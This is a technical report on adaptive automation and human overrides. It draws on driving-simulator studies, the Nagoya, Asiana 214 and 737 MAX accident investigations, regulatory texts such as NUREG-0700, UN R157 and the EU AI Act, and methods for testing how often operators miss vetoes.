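Cabrall and colleagues tried a different way to keep people involved. In four of their seven groups, the student drove and the automation took over only if the student was distracted, meaning that an eye tracker had detected a long enough look away from the screen. In two of these groups, the car also had to be about to leave the road or hit something before the automation took over.

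The students in these groups responded to the obstacles more reliably than those who supervised the automation, and kept to the lane better than students with no automation. The version that waited for a real danger made fewer unnecessary interventions without making the driving less safe. Students were about as satisfied with it as others were with automated driving, but students disliked the version that stepped in at every long glance.

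The comparison with supervision is imperfect because the researchers judged responses differently in the two cases. They looked for changes in steering and braking among the supervisors, while an experimenter judged whether each student with a backup had noticed the obstacle. A technical fault also caused the system to treat a student as distracted after three seconds of looking away instead of the intended one and a half. That delay was longer than the two seconds available for the motorcycle.

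The students in two of the groups did not know that the backup existed, and the display never mentioned it. Cabrall and colleagues hoped that hiding the backup would discourage people from relying on it, and they found no appreciable harm. But hiding a mode works against mode awareness, and the drives lasted less than three minutes. A driver who felt the car steer by itself for the first time on a real road could easily steer against it. After several such episodes, the driver would know that the backup exists and could start to rely on it.

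### Overriding automation that was right

Operators sometimes override automation that was doing the right thing, as the remote operators did when they stepped in more often without an alert. The students made a similar mistake with their vetoes, which seem to have made a machine's results slightly worse. A driver who takes over early can also brake hard or swerve abruptly where the automation would have manoeuvred smoothly.

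Unnecessary overrides are hard to avoid because good automation is rarely wrong. Suppose it takes 1,000 actions, of which ten are wrong. The operator catches eight of those ten but also overrides 2 percent of the 990 correct actions, so about 20 of the 28 overrides are unnecessary. These overrides do more good than harm overall only if a wrong action does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as an unnecessary override.

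If the automation improves to one error in 1,000 actions and the operator stays just as suspicious, they still make about 20 unnecessary overrides but prevent less than one error on average. Their overrides are then worthwhile only if an error does at least 25 times or so as much harm as an unnecessary override. That is probably true of a collision, but it may not be true of an error in a routine task such as sorting messages.

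Showing the operator what the automation has detected and intends to do addresses the cause of the unneeded overrides. If a car's display shows that it has detected the cyclist ahead and is about to slow down, the driver has less reason to grab the wheel. If the display does not show the cyclist, the driver knows to brake. Making the override slower would be the wrong response, because it would also delay the eight overrides that were needed and would not help the operator tell them from the unneeded ones.

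Automation can make the same mistake by overriding a person who was right. The backup that took over at every long glance often did so when the student was in no danger, which led to low satisfaction ratings. In a real car, a driver who finds the interventions pointless may switch the backup off and lose its protection when a glance does last too long. In the simulator, it worked to have the backup take over only when there was evidence of danger as well as distraction.

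## What do accident investigations show about overrides?

Take-over experiments usually use an override that works. In four airline accidents between 1994 and 2019, the automation responded when pilots intervened but did not give them full control. At Nagoya, the override stopped only part of the autopilot. At San Francisco, the override left the automatic thrust control in a mode that no longer held the aircraft's speed. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the override worked for only a few seconds at a time.

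None of these aircraft had adaptive automation in the strict sense. Their systems changed mode because a pilot moved a control or a sensor reading passed a limit, not to adjust the pilots' share of the work. The accidents are therefore evidence about overrides and mode changes, but not about workload-based triggers.

### Nagoya: pushing against the autopilot

On the evening of 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R, was hand-flying the approach to Nagoya, Japan. The times below come from the Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

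| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | At about 1,070 feet, the first officer trips the go-around lever by mistake. Thrust rises and the aircraft levels off above its descent path. |
| 20:14:18 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which start in go-around mode. The first officer is pushing the control wheel forward to descend. |
| 20:14:37 | The stabiliser reaches its nose-up limit of 12.3 degrees, from 5.3 degrees. |
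| 20:14:49 | The first officer disconnects both autopilots. The stabiliser stays at its limit. |
| 20:14:57 | An automatic protection against stalling raises the thrust, which pushes the nose up further. |
| 20:15:03 | The captain takes over and pushes the wheel fully forward. |
| 20:15:11 | The captain gives up the landing and increases thrust. The aircraft climbs steeply. |
| 20:15:25 | The stall warning sounds. |
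| 20:15:45 | The aircraft hits the ground. |

The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (1994), reported that only seven of the 271 people on board survived.

A pilot's control wheel moves the elevators, the hinged flaps at the back of the tail. The stabiliser is the whole horizontal tail surface, about three times as large, and the autopilot can move it too. On this aircraft, pushing the wheel hard enough disconnected the autopilot from the elevators for as long as the push lasted, but not from the stabiliser. To climb, the autopilot tilted the stabiliser nose-up while the first officer held the elevators nose-down. At first the two cancelled out and the aircraft flew level, so the growing conflict did not show in its flight path.

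The crew had little else to warn them about the stabiliser. Two indicators on the central pedestal showed its position, and two striped wheels turned as it moved, but the pedestal is not always in the pilots' view and the cockpit was dark. The aircraft also had a warning sound for continuous stabiliser movement, and Airbus originally designed this sound to work with the autopilot on. British regulators wanted it reduced because it went off too often during automatic landings, and Airbus disabled it entirely for autopilot flight.

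The pilots knew about the mode. The display showed GO AROUND, and the captain pointed this out at 20:14:30 and again at 20:14:45. But pressing the landing mode button, the obvious way to leave the mode, had no effect because a pilot first had to select both a different vertical mode and a different lateral mode. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the crew had probably tried only the landing button. The manual was also misleading. If a pilot changed only the vertical mode, GO AROUND disappeared from the display although part of the function was still active.

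The reason the first officer kept pushing is less clear. The captain told him to, and may not have realised the autopilots were on. He may also have thought a pilot could safely push against them, either from his experience on the Boeing 747 or because the A300 lets pilots help the autopilot in this way when it is joining the descent path. Airbus described the override as a protection against a faulty autopilot, while a caution in the manual prohibited overriding one that was working normally. The manual did not explain how a pilot could tell whether the autopilot was faulty.

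The aircraft already had a quick override, a button that disconnected the autopilots. The first officer pressed it 31 seconds after the autopilots came on, 12 seconds after the stabiliser had reached its limit. The stabiliser moved seven degrees in 19 seconds, so if it moved steadily, disconnecting after five seconds would have left it less than two degrees from where it started. Disconnecting gave him back the controls, but he could not push the nose down. Like the drivers whose steering ratio had changed, he did not know why the aircraft now responded differently. The trim switch could have moved the stabiliser back, but the captain later used it only in short bursts.

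#### A modification that came too late

Airbus had already designed the missing safeguard, an override that fully disconnects the autopilot. After a similar incident in 1985, it made the autopilot disconnect when a force of more than 15 kilograms was applied to the control wheel, except in go-around mode and in the last part of an automatic landing. Two more incidents, at Helsinki in 1989 and Moscow in 1991, began with a change to go-around mode. In June 1993, Airbus offered a modification that extended the disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet.

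Airbus classed this modification as recommended, not mandatory. China Airlines decided to modify each flight control computer when it next needed repair, and none needed repair in the ten months before the accident. The Commission thought the modification would have disconnected the autopilots and prevented the conflict. French regulators made it compulsory in August 1994 with a deadline of 24 months, while the FAA gave operators 60 days.

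The Commission pointed out that even the modified aircraft could trim against its pilot below 400 feet. The NTSB went further and recommended that the autopilot disconnect at any altitude and in any mode. It also recommended an alert whenever the stabiliser moved, regardless of the cause.

The drawback of full disconnection is that a pilot who bumps the wheel near the ground could switch off the autopilot by accident. The force threshold reduces this risk, and a loud alarm makes an accidental disconnection easier to notice. The partial override at Nagoya was worse because it created a conflict between pilot and autopilot that grew for as long as the pilot kept pushing.

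### San Francisco: moving the thrust levers

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying, an experienced captain still completing his training on the 777, selected an autopilot mode called flight level change, expecting to descend faster. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an NTSB investigator thought the pilot had forgotten that he set the target altitude to 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier, in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so the autopilot began to climb.

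The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which was a reasonable way to stop the climb. But the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) explains that moving the levers also put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts the engines to hold a chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD. In that mode the levers stay where the pilot leaves them. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

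Cox, who investigated the crew's actions for the NTSB, reports in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the thrust levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the aircraft descended from 1,500 feet to 86 feet and slowed from 169 knots to 109. A pilot pushed the levers forward 28 seconds after the speed first fell below the chosen approach speed of 137 knots. The aircraft struck a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

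The aircraft announced the change by displaying HOLD in green in front of each pilot, but gave no notice of what the mode meant. Boeing had introduced HOLD so that pilots could briefly adjust the thrust without switching the autothrottle off. Many of the 777 pilots whom investigators interviewed did not know that the autothrottle could then stay dormant. The manual was unclear about it, and the training slides left it out. One instructor had seen it happen several times and warned his students, including the pilot flying that day, but the airline never added his warning to its manuals. A notice such as "Autothrottle will not hold speed" would at least have told a pilot who read it what to watch.

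Three actions would have protected the speed:

- **Pushing the levers forward by hand.** Cox thought that the crew would have landed safely if they had done this at 500 feet.
- **Switching the autothrottle off completely.** The 777 has a feature that engages the autothrottle if the speed falls too low. According to Informa Markets, it works when the autothrottle is fully disconnected but not when it is in HOLD.
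- **Turning off both flight directors, the displays that guide the pilot's steering.** NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from its investigation, shows that this would have returned the autothrottle to the mode that holds speed. The crew turned off one and then the other, but the two were never off at the same moment.

The second of these is the strangest, because taking more control away from the autothrottle would have kept a protection that taking less away removed. Nobody could work that out from the levers, and the consequences of an override should not depend on such obscure details.

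The crew could also see the speed, and the weather was clear. The NTSB listed the probable cause as the crew's handling of the descent, the unintended deactivation of speed control, poor monitoring of the speed and a late decision to abandon the landing. It treated the automation's complexity, and Boeing's and Asiana's descriptions of it, as only contributing factors. Asiana put more weight on the design. As KQED reported, the airline argued that the autothrottle should have kept holding the speed, and American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. These positions are compatible, because a better notice might have prevented the error that better monitoring would have caught.

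The aircraft also lacked a later warning suited to the approach, because its low-speed alert was designed for cruising flight, where a crew has height to spare. The crew realised about 200 feet above the ground that they were low and slow, but they tried to climb away only below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so. At the descent rate recorded at 500 feet, the aircraft would lose 100 feet in five seconds. An alert for the approach has to come earlier, and the NTSB suggested that it should account for speed, height and engine response time.

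The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the FAA to set up a panel to develop requirements for such alerts, to review how the 777's automation controls speed, and to require better training on the autothrottle. The NTSB can only recommend changes, and it did not ask Boeing to remove HOLD.

### The 737 MAX: an override that expired

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changes how the aircraft handles. Boeing added software, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor showed the nose too high. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The Independent reported that the Indonesian investigators mainly blamed Boeing. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019),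 which summarises the findings of Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), lists as design faults that MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was faulty, and that Boeing had not told the pilots about the system.

The pilots could stop MCAS with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor reading was still high, MCAS could start again seconds after they released the switches. The same faulty sensor also set off other warnings, and to a crew who had never heard of MCAS, each nose-down movement could look like a new problem.

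A simplified example shows why an override that expires is dangerous. Suppose the automation lowers the trim by one unit a second for up to ten seconds. The pilot can stop it and raise the trim at the same rate, but the automation starts again five seconds after the pilot stops trimming.

| Pilot stops it after | Pilot then trims back for | Length of each cycle | Units lost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
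| 3 s | 3 s | 11 s | 0 |
| 3 s | 2 s | 10 s | 6 |
| 8 s | 5 s | 18 s | 10 |

The first pilot responds perfectly but must do so more than five times a minute, which leaves little time to find the cause. The second responds just as quickly but lets go a second early each time, and after 100 seconds has lost as much as if one automatic command had run in full unopposed. The example leaves out speed, which can make a real aircraft harder to control as the nose drops.

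The 737 MAX had a lasting override, a pair of switches that cut power to the trim motor. But these also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, leaving them with a wheel to turn by hand. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the crew cut the power, could not move the wheel against the force of the air, and switched the power back on. MCAS then lowered the nose again, and the plane crashed, killing 157 people. An override is hard to keep in place if it also disables a tool the operator needs.

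Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide within days. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, with redesigned software that compares two sensors and acts only once each time the nose rises too high. The software also limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that a pilot can overcome the movement by pulling on the control column. Comparing two sensors makes false activations less likely, and the limits on MCAS make a false activation easier to survive, even if the crew does not work out what is happening.

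### How quickly did designers expect pilots to respond?

Any design that relies on an override includes an assumption about how long the operator will take to use it. According to *lion air flight 610*, an unsigned summary of the Indonesian report, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS fault immediately and override it with the ordinary flight controls, without needing exceptional skill or strength. Near the end of the flight, the first officer was pulling on the control column with 103 pounds (about 47 kilograms) of force.

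The assumption does not separate the time needed to recognise a fault from the time needed to press a switch. A pilot who already knows what is wrong can press a switch within a second or two. Recognising an unfamiliar fault takes longer and may not happen at all. At Nagoya, the captain pointed out the incorrect mode 12 seconds after the autopilots came on, but the first officer did not disconnect them for another 19 seconds. At San Francisco, the crew took 28 seconds to respond to a falling speed that all of them could see.

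These times come from crews who crashed, and crews who respond quickly rarely appear in accident reports, so the times are weak evidence of how long pilots usually take. Investigators did know of some crews who survived. The Airbus incidents of 1985, 1989 and 1991 involved the same kind of conflict as Nagoya, and the Lion Air aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight but landed. The same fault on the same aircraft can therefore have very different outcomes with different crews.

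Training can help crews recognise a problem sooner, but the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission doubted that routine training could fully prepare them for rare situations under high stress. It recommended that the French authorities and Airbus review the automation, including its modes and warnings, taking into account how people behave in emergencies. As in the take-over experiments, the slowest responses matter most. If a system can cause harm before a slow operator responds, it should have less authority or warn the operator earlier.

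### How could an adaptive system repeat these failures?

An adaptive assistant for air traffic controllers could fail in each of these ways. Suppose a controller takes back a flight because the assistant planned a poor route. If the assistant stops changing the route but keeps arranging the handover to the next sector under its old plan, the override is partial, as at Nagoya. The controller sees the flight return to their side of the screen and has no reason to suspect that the assistant is still working on it. An override should stop everything the automation is doing for that flight.

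The same kind of failure as in San Francisco would occur if taking a flight back from the assistant also switched off a reminder that the controller relied on. The assistant might stop warning about late handovers because it no longer handled them. The display should then show "No handover reminders for this flight." It would be even better to separate the two functions, so that taking over the work never removes a warning about it.

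The 737 MAX failure is the most likely of the three, because an override, like a veto, doesn't change the workload trigger, so the assistant could take the flight again a few seconds later. CODA's published rules have the same gap when a controller switches the system to Manual. The wait that should follow a veto would help, but it isn't enough after an override, because the controller has seen the automation act and rejected the result. The assistant should leave that flight alone until the controller offers it back.

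For an override to last, the controller must also keep the same tools. If taking back a flight disabled the route-planning software, a busy controller would soon have to return the flight to the assistant to get the software back, much as the Ethiopian crew had to restore the power. The controller should be able to use the planning software by hand while the automatic part stays off.

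## What do the rules require, and how can a design be tested?

The rules that deal most directly with adaptive automation are non-binding guidance. The binding rules cover particular products, such as cars, or AI in general. None of the texts below sets a hysteresis gap or a minimum dwell time, and only the rules for cars set times in seconds.

### Guidance

The most detailed guidance is in O'Hara and Fleger's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020), known as NUREG-0700 Revision 3, which NRC staff use to review nuclear control rooms. It has five guidelines on adaptive automation:

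- **9.6-1:** Designers should define in advance what the operator and the automation do in each mode.
- **9.6-2:** Operators should have controls for changing the automation.
- **9.6-3:** Operators should get notice of a coming change that they did not request, with enough time to override it.
- **9.6-4:** The interface should identify what triggered the change and how the automation has changed.
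- **9.6-5:** The interface should confirm that the change has taken place.

Guidelines 9.6-3 and 9.6-4 cover most of an intent preview. A note to 9.6-3 also mentions time to "block" a change, which is in effect a veto window. But the guideline specifies only "adequate time", so a designer could choose five seconds, which air traffic controllers have called much too short.

Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes, in *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, checked whether these guidelines are enough to review an adaptive system. They found no guidance on how many modes a system should have, how long a mode should last or where to set the triggering thresholds. An appendix warns that switching can disturb the operator's work and that designers should take care over triggers, but it gives no values. The operator should have time to override a change that the system started, but they found no guideline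 on the control for doing so. O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) published a fourth revision of the guidelines in January. Its summary lists no substantive changes to the section on automation, so these gaps probably remain.

Other American guidance is less detailed. O'Hara and Higgins quote nine guidelines from the 2003 edition of the FAA's Human Factors Design Standard. Under one, adaptive automation should not turn on unexpectedly or when the user may not want help. Under another, it should turn on when the user ignores "a critical amount of information", an amount the standard does not define.

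The 2007 text of NASA's spacecraft standard, NASA-STD-3001, requires that operators have information on the status of the automation, including when it changes level. O'Hara and Higgins consider this essentially the same as guideline 9.6-3. But 9.6-3 calls for notice before the change, while a display that showed the new level only once it was active could satisfy NASA's wording. The difference matters because pilots often miss changes announced only as they happen.

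The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, is also guidance. It distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that works with them as a team, and sets general objectives for explaining the AI's output and sharing tasks.

### Binding rules

Vehicle rules are more specific. The UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers international vehicle rules. Its *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed within a lane and the driver is allowed to do something else. The United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation, which came into force in January 2021.

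When the car needs the driver to resume control, it issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a take-over request. Any built-in screen that the driver is using for something else must then switch off at once, as UNECE explains in the introduction. If the driver does not respond, the car brings itself to a stop, but except after a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop. This gives drivers longer than the seven seconds used in many experiments. The driver can override the steering at any time, and the manufacturer must set the force needed high enough to prevent accidental overrides.

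GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a British proposal from May to replace "override" with "deactivate" in the introduction. The two actions can differ, as at San Francisco, where moving the thrust levers overrode the autothrottle without switching it off.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed while the driver keeps watching the road. Its main protection is therefore to require the system to detect and warn an inattentive driver. The driver can take over at any time.

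The European Union's AI Act applies more broadly. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. The article also covers the risk that people rely on the system too much. It does not specify any times or mention mode changes. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a law that came into force in July postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Cars have their own approval law, so Article 14 affects them only indirectly.

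| Text | Status | Hysteresis or dwell time | Notice of a change | Veto or override | Times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUREG-0700 | Guidance | No | Yes, beforehand | Time to block or override | No |
| FAA standard (2003) | Design standard | No | Change should not be unexpected | No | No |
| NASA-STD-3001 (2007) | Design standard | No | When the level changes | Not specified | No |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance | No | General objectives | General objectives | No |
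| UN Regulation 157 | Binding where adopted | No | Yes, beforehand | Override | At least 10 s |
| UN Regulation 171 | Binding where adopted | No | Mainly warnings about inattention | Override | For warnings |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, not yet in application | No | No | Override and stop | No |

The design standards usually bind a supplier only through a contract. None of the texts protects operators against oscillation, so a designer has to show by testing that the thresholds and timers work. Higgins and colleagues note that NRC reviewers can accept test results when there is no fixed criterion.

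### Testing the trigger without an operator

A tester can check the thresholds and timers in software before any operator uses the system. The tester feeds the system a simulated workload, holds demand constant and counts the mode changes.

A faulty design may oscillate only in a narrow range of demand, so the tester has to try many levels. The earlier system with thresholds of 65 and 55 oscillates only at demands between 65 and 75, so a test at 80 would miss the fault. Testing demands from 60 to 90 in steps of two, for half an hour each, would find it in eight hours of simulated time. The tester should repeat the runs with different amounts of relief, since operators differ.

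Replaying recorded workload can also hide the fault. If the recording comes from an operator who worked without automation at a steady 70, the system switches on once and stays on, because the recorded reading never falls. With a real operator, the automation would lower the reading and the system would keep switching on and off. The replay has to subtract this reduction in workload whenever the automation is on.

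Tests of sensor dropout should include several faults:

- The signal disappears for a few seconds, several times a minute.
- The signal disappears and does not return.
- The reading freezes at its last value.
- The system's confidence in the reading wavers around its minimum.

Each fault needs testing at both high and low demand, because a system that treats a missing reading as zero will behave correctly when the automation is already off. A good design should change mode at most once, to its fallback, and tell the operator why. It should also leave no task without an owner, which the tester can check in the log. According to Higgins and colleagues, the NRC's criteria for validating a control room already call for tests with failed sensors and failed automation.

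### Testing with operators

Before a simulator test, specialists can review the design for obvious problems. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) presents 14 rules of thumb developed from a review of 120 articles. Thirteen practitioners each used the rules to score two technologies from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied). One rule is to show current information alongside past and expected future values, and a preview of mode changes should do the same. Such a review is inexpensive, but its scores do not indicate how many vetoes operators will miss.

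#### A cancelled preview

The tester raises the workload reading until the system announces a change, then lowers it so that the system cancels the change. A few seconds later, the tester freezes the simulation and asks the operator which mode is active and who is responsible for each task. An operator who believes the change happened has missed the cancellation.

The test should also measure how cancellations affect responses to later notices. One group could use a setting that cancels 8 percent of its notices and another a setting that cancels 74 percent, the two extremes in the earlier example. Both groups would then get the same genuine notice with the same warning time. If the second group responds more slowly or not at all, the extra warning has done more harm than good.

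#### A veto under high workload

The tester needs a proposal that the operator should clearly refuse. For example, the assistant could offer to take a flight for which the controller has just agreed a different plan with the next sector. The proposal should arrive while the controller is busy with radio calls, and the tester should use a rating or a second task to confirm that workload was high.

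An operator may press the veto key too late or never notice the proposal. The tester should count these cases separately because they need different remedies. Eye tracking can help tell them apart, although an operator may look at a notice without understanding it. The test should also include useful proposals to show how often operators veto changes they would have wanted.

#### An override followed by manual work

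In the test, the controller takes back a flight while the workload reading is still above the threshold, then works manually for at least ten minutes. The test must outlast any wait built into the system, because a three-minute test would miss an assistant that waits five minutes before taking the flight again.

During those minutes, the tester also checks for the other override failures described in the previous section, such as a lost reminder or a disabled planning tool.

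### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Mode changes per hour | All changes, compared with the number that the scenario called for |
| Reversals | Returns to the previous mode within a set time, with no matching change in demand |
| Missed vetoes | Unwanted changes that took effect, as a share of unwanted changes proposed |
| Control after take-over | Errors in the first minute and afterwards, compared with the same person's continuous manual work |

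The number of mode changes per hour is not enough on its own to identify oscillation. Twelve changes an hour may be appropriate if traffic rises and falls six times in that hour, but they are oscillation if traffic stays constant. Counting reversals within a set time can distinguish these cases only if the set time is longer than the minimum dwell time. In the earlier example, a five-minute minimum dwell time slowed the loop to 12 changes an hour. A tester who counted only reversals within two minutes would find none, because the system held each mode for five minutes.

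The first minute after a take-over has its own count because drivers can need more than half of it to settle.

Higgins and colleagues point out that adaptive systems are harder to score because the operator's main tasks change with the mode. If nobody changes a transponder code, the omission is the operator's error in one mode and the automation's in another. The log should therefore record whether the operator or the automation was responsible for each task at every moment. Scores should also include the operator's awareness of what the automation is doing, not only of the traffic or the plant.

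The results should include the slowest vetoes and take-overs as well as the averages. O'Hara and Higgins quote Skraaning and Strand (2015), who advise judging a control room by its lowest scores as well as its typical ones.

### What to compare it with

A test should compare the adaptive system with each mode held fixed for a whole session at the same levels of demand, not only with manual work. If one fixed mode does as well, the designer could use it and avoid mode changes.

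The sessions should include automation failures, because high fixed automation tends to do well until it fails. Testers could also remove one safeguard at a time and compare the results, which the Madrid simulation of CODA did not do.

These comparisons need many people. Johnson's pooled estimate of the gain in task performance from adaptive automation was 0.35 within-group standard deviations. An experiment with two separate groups would need about 130 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of that size. Having the same people work in every mode usually reduces the number needed, but practice in one mode can affect performance in the next, so the order of modes should vary from person to person.

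### How many trials are enough?

Suppose operators make 300 vetoes in a test and miss none. The true rate of missed vetoes could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not appear in 300 trials. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no miss in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If operators miss a fraction p of vetoes, the chance of no misses in 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.01, so at 95 percent confidence, 300 trials without a miss support only the claim that operators miss fewer than about 1 percent of vetoes. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

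| Vetoes tested, none missed | Supported claim about the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | Under 9.5% |
| 100 | Under 3.0% |
| 300 | Under 1.0% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.3% |
| 3,000 | Under 0.1% |

A single miss raises the number of trials needed to support a claim that operators miss under 1 percent of vetoes from about 300 to 473, and two misses raise it to 628. A good design can also fail the test. If operators miss one veto in 200, half the allowed rate, the chance of 300 trials without a miss is only 22 percent. The designer should choose the number of trials and how many misses to allow before the test, because adding trials until the result looks good weakens the claim.

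The trials are rarely independent. If 20 controllers each make 15 vetoes, some will be consistently slower than others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's trials. With m = 15 and ρ = 0.2, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 79 independent ones, which supports a claim of under 3.7 percent. More controllers with fewer trials each would give better evidence. Repeating the test also makes people expect the change, so only the first unexpected change each person meets is a fair test of surprise.

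Finding 300 occasions for a veto is also difficult. If operators object to 5 percent of proposals, the test needs about 6,000 proposals. The tester can stage more unwanted proposals, but operators who learn that half of all proposals are bad will check each one more carefully than they would at work. A compromise is to keep bad proposals rare for most participants and make them frequent for a separate group, to see how much the frequency affects the results.

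Small tests are still useful because they can expose a bad design. In the earlier example of a ten-second window, 15 percent of vetoes came too late. Twenty independent trials would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one late veto. Testers can therefore start with a few operators, fix the obvious faults and save the large test for the final design.

Even the largest simulator test cannot show that operators will almost never miss a veto, so designers should keep measuring once the system is in use. The log will not record when an operator wanted to veto a change but missed the chance. It will record an override shortly after a change takes effect, which is often a sign of a missed veto. Counting these overrides would estimate missed vetoes in real work, although it would leave out unwanted changes that nobody noticed.
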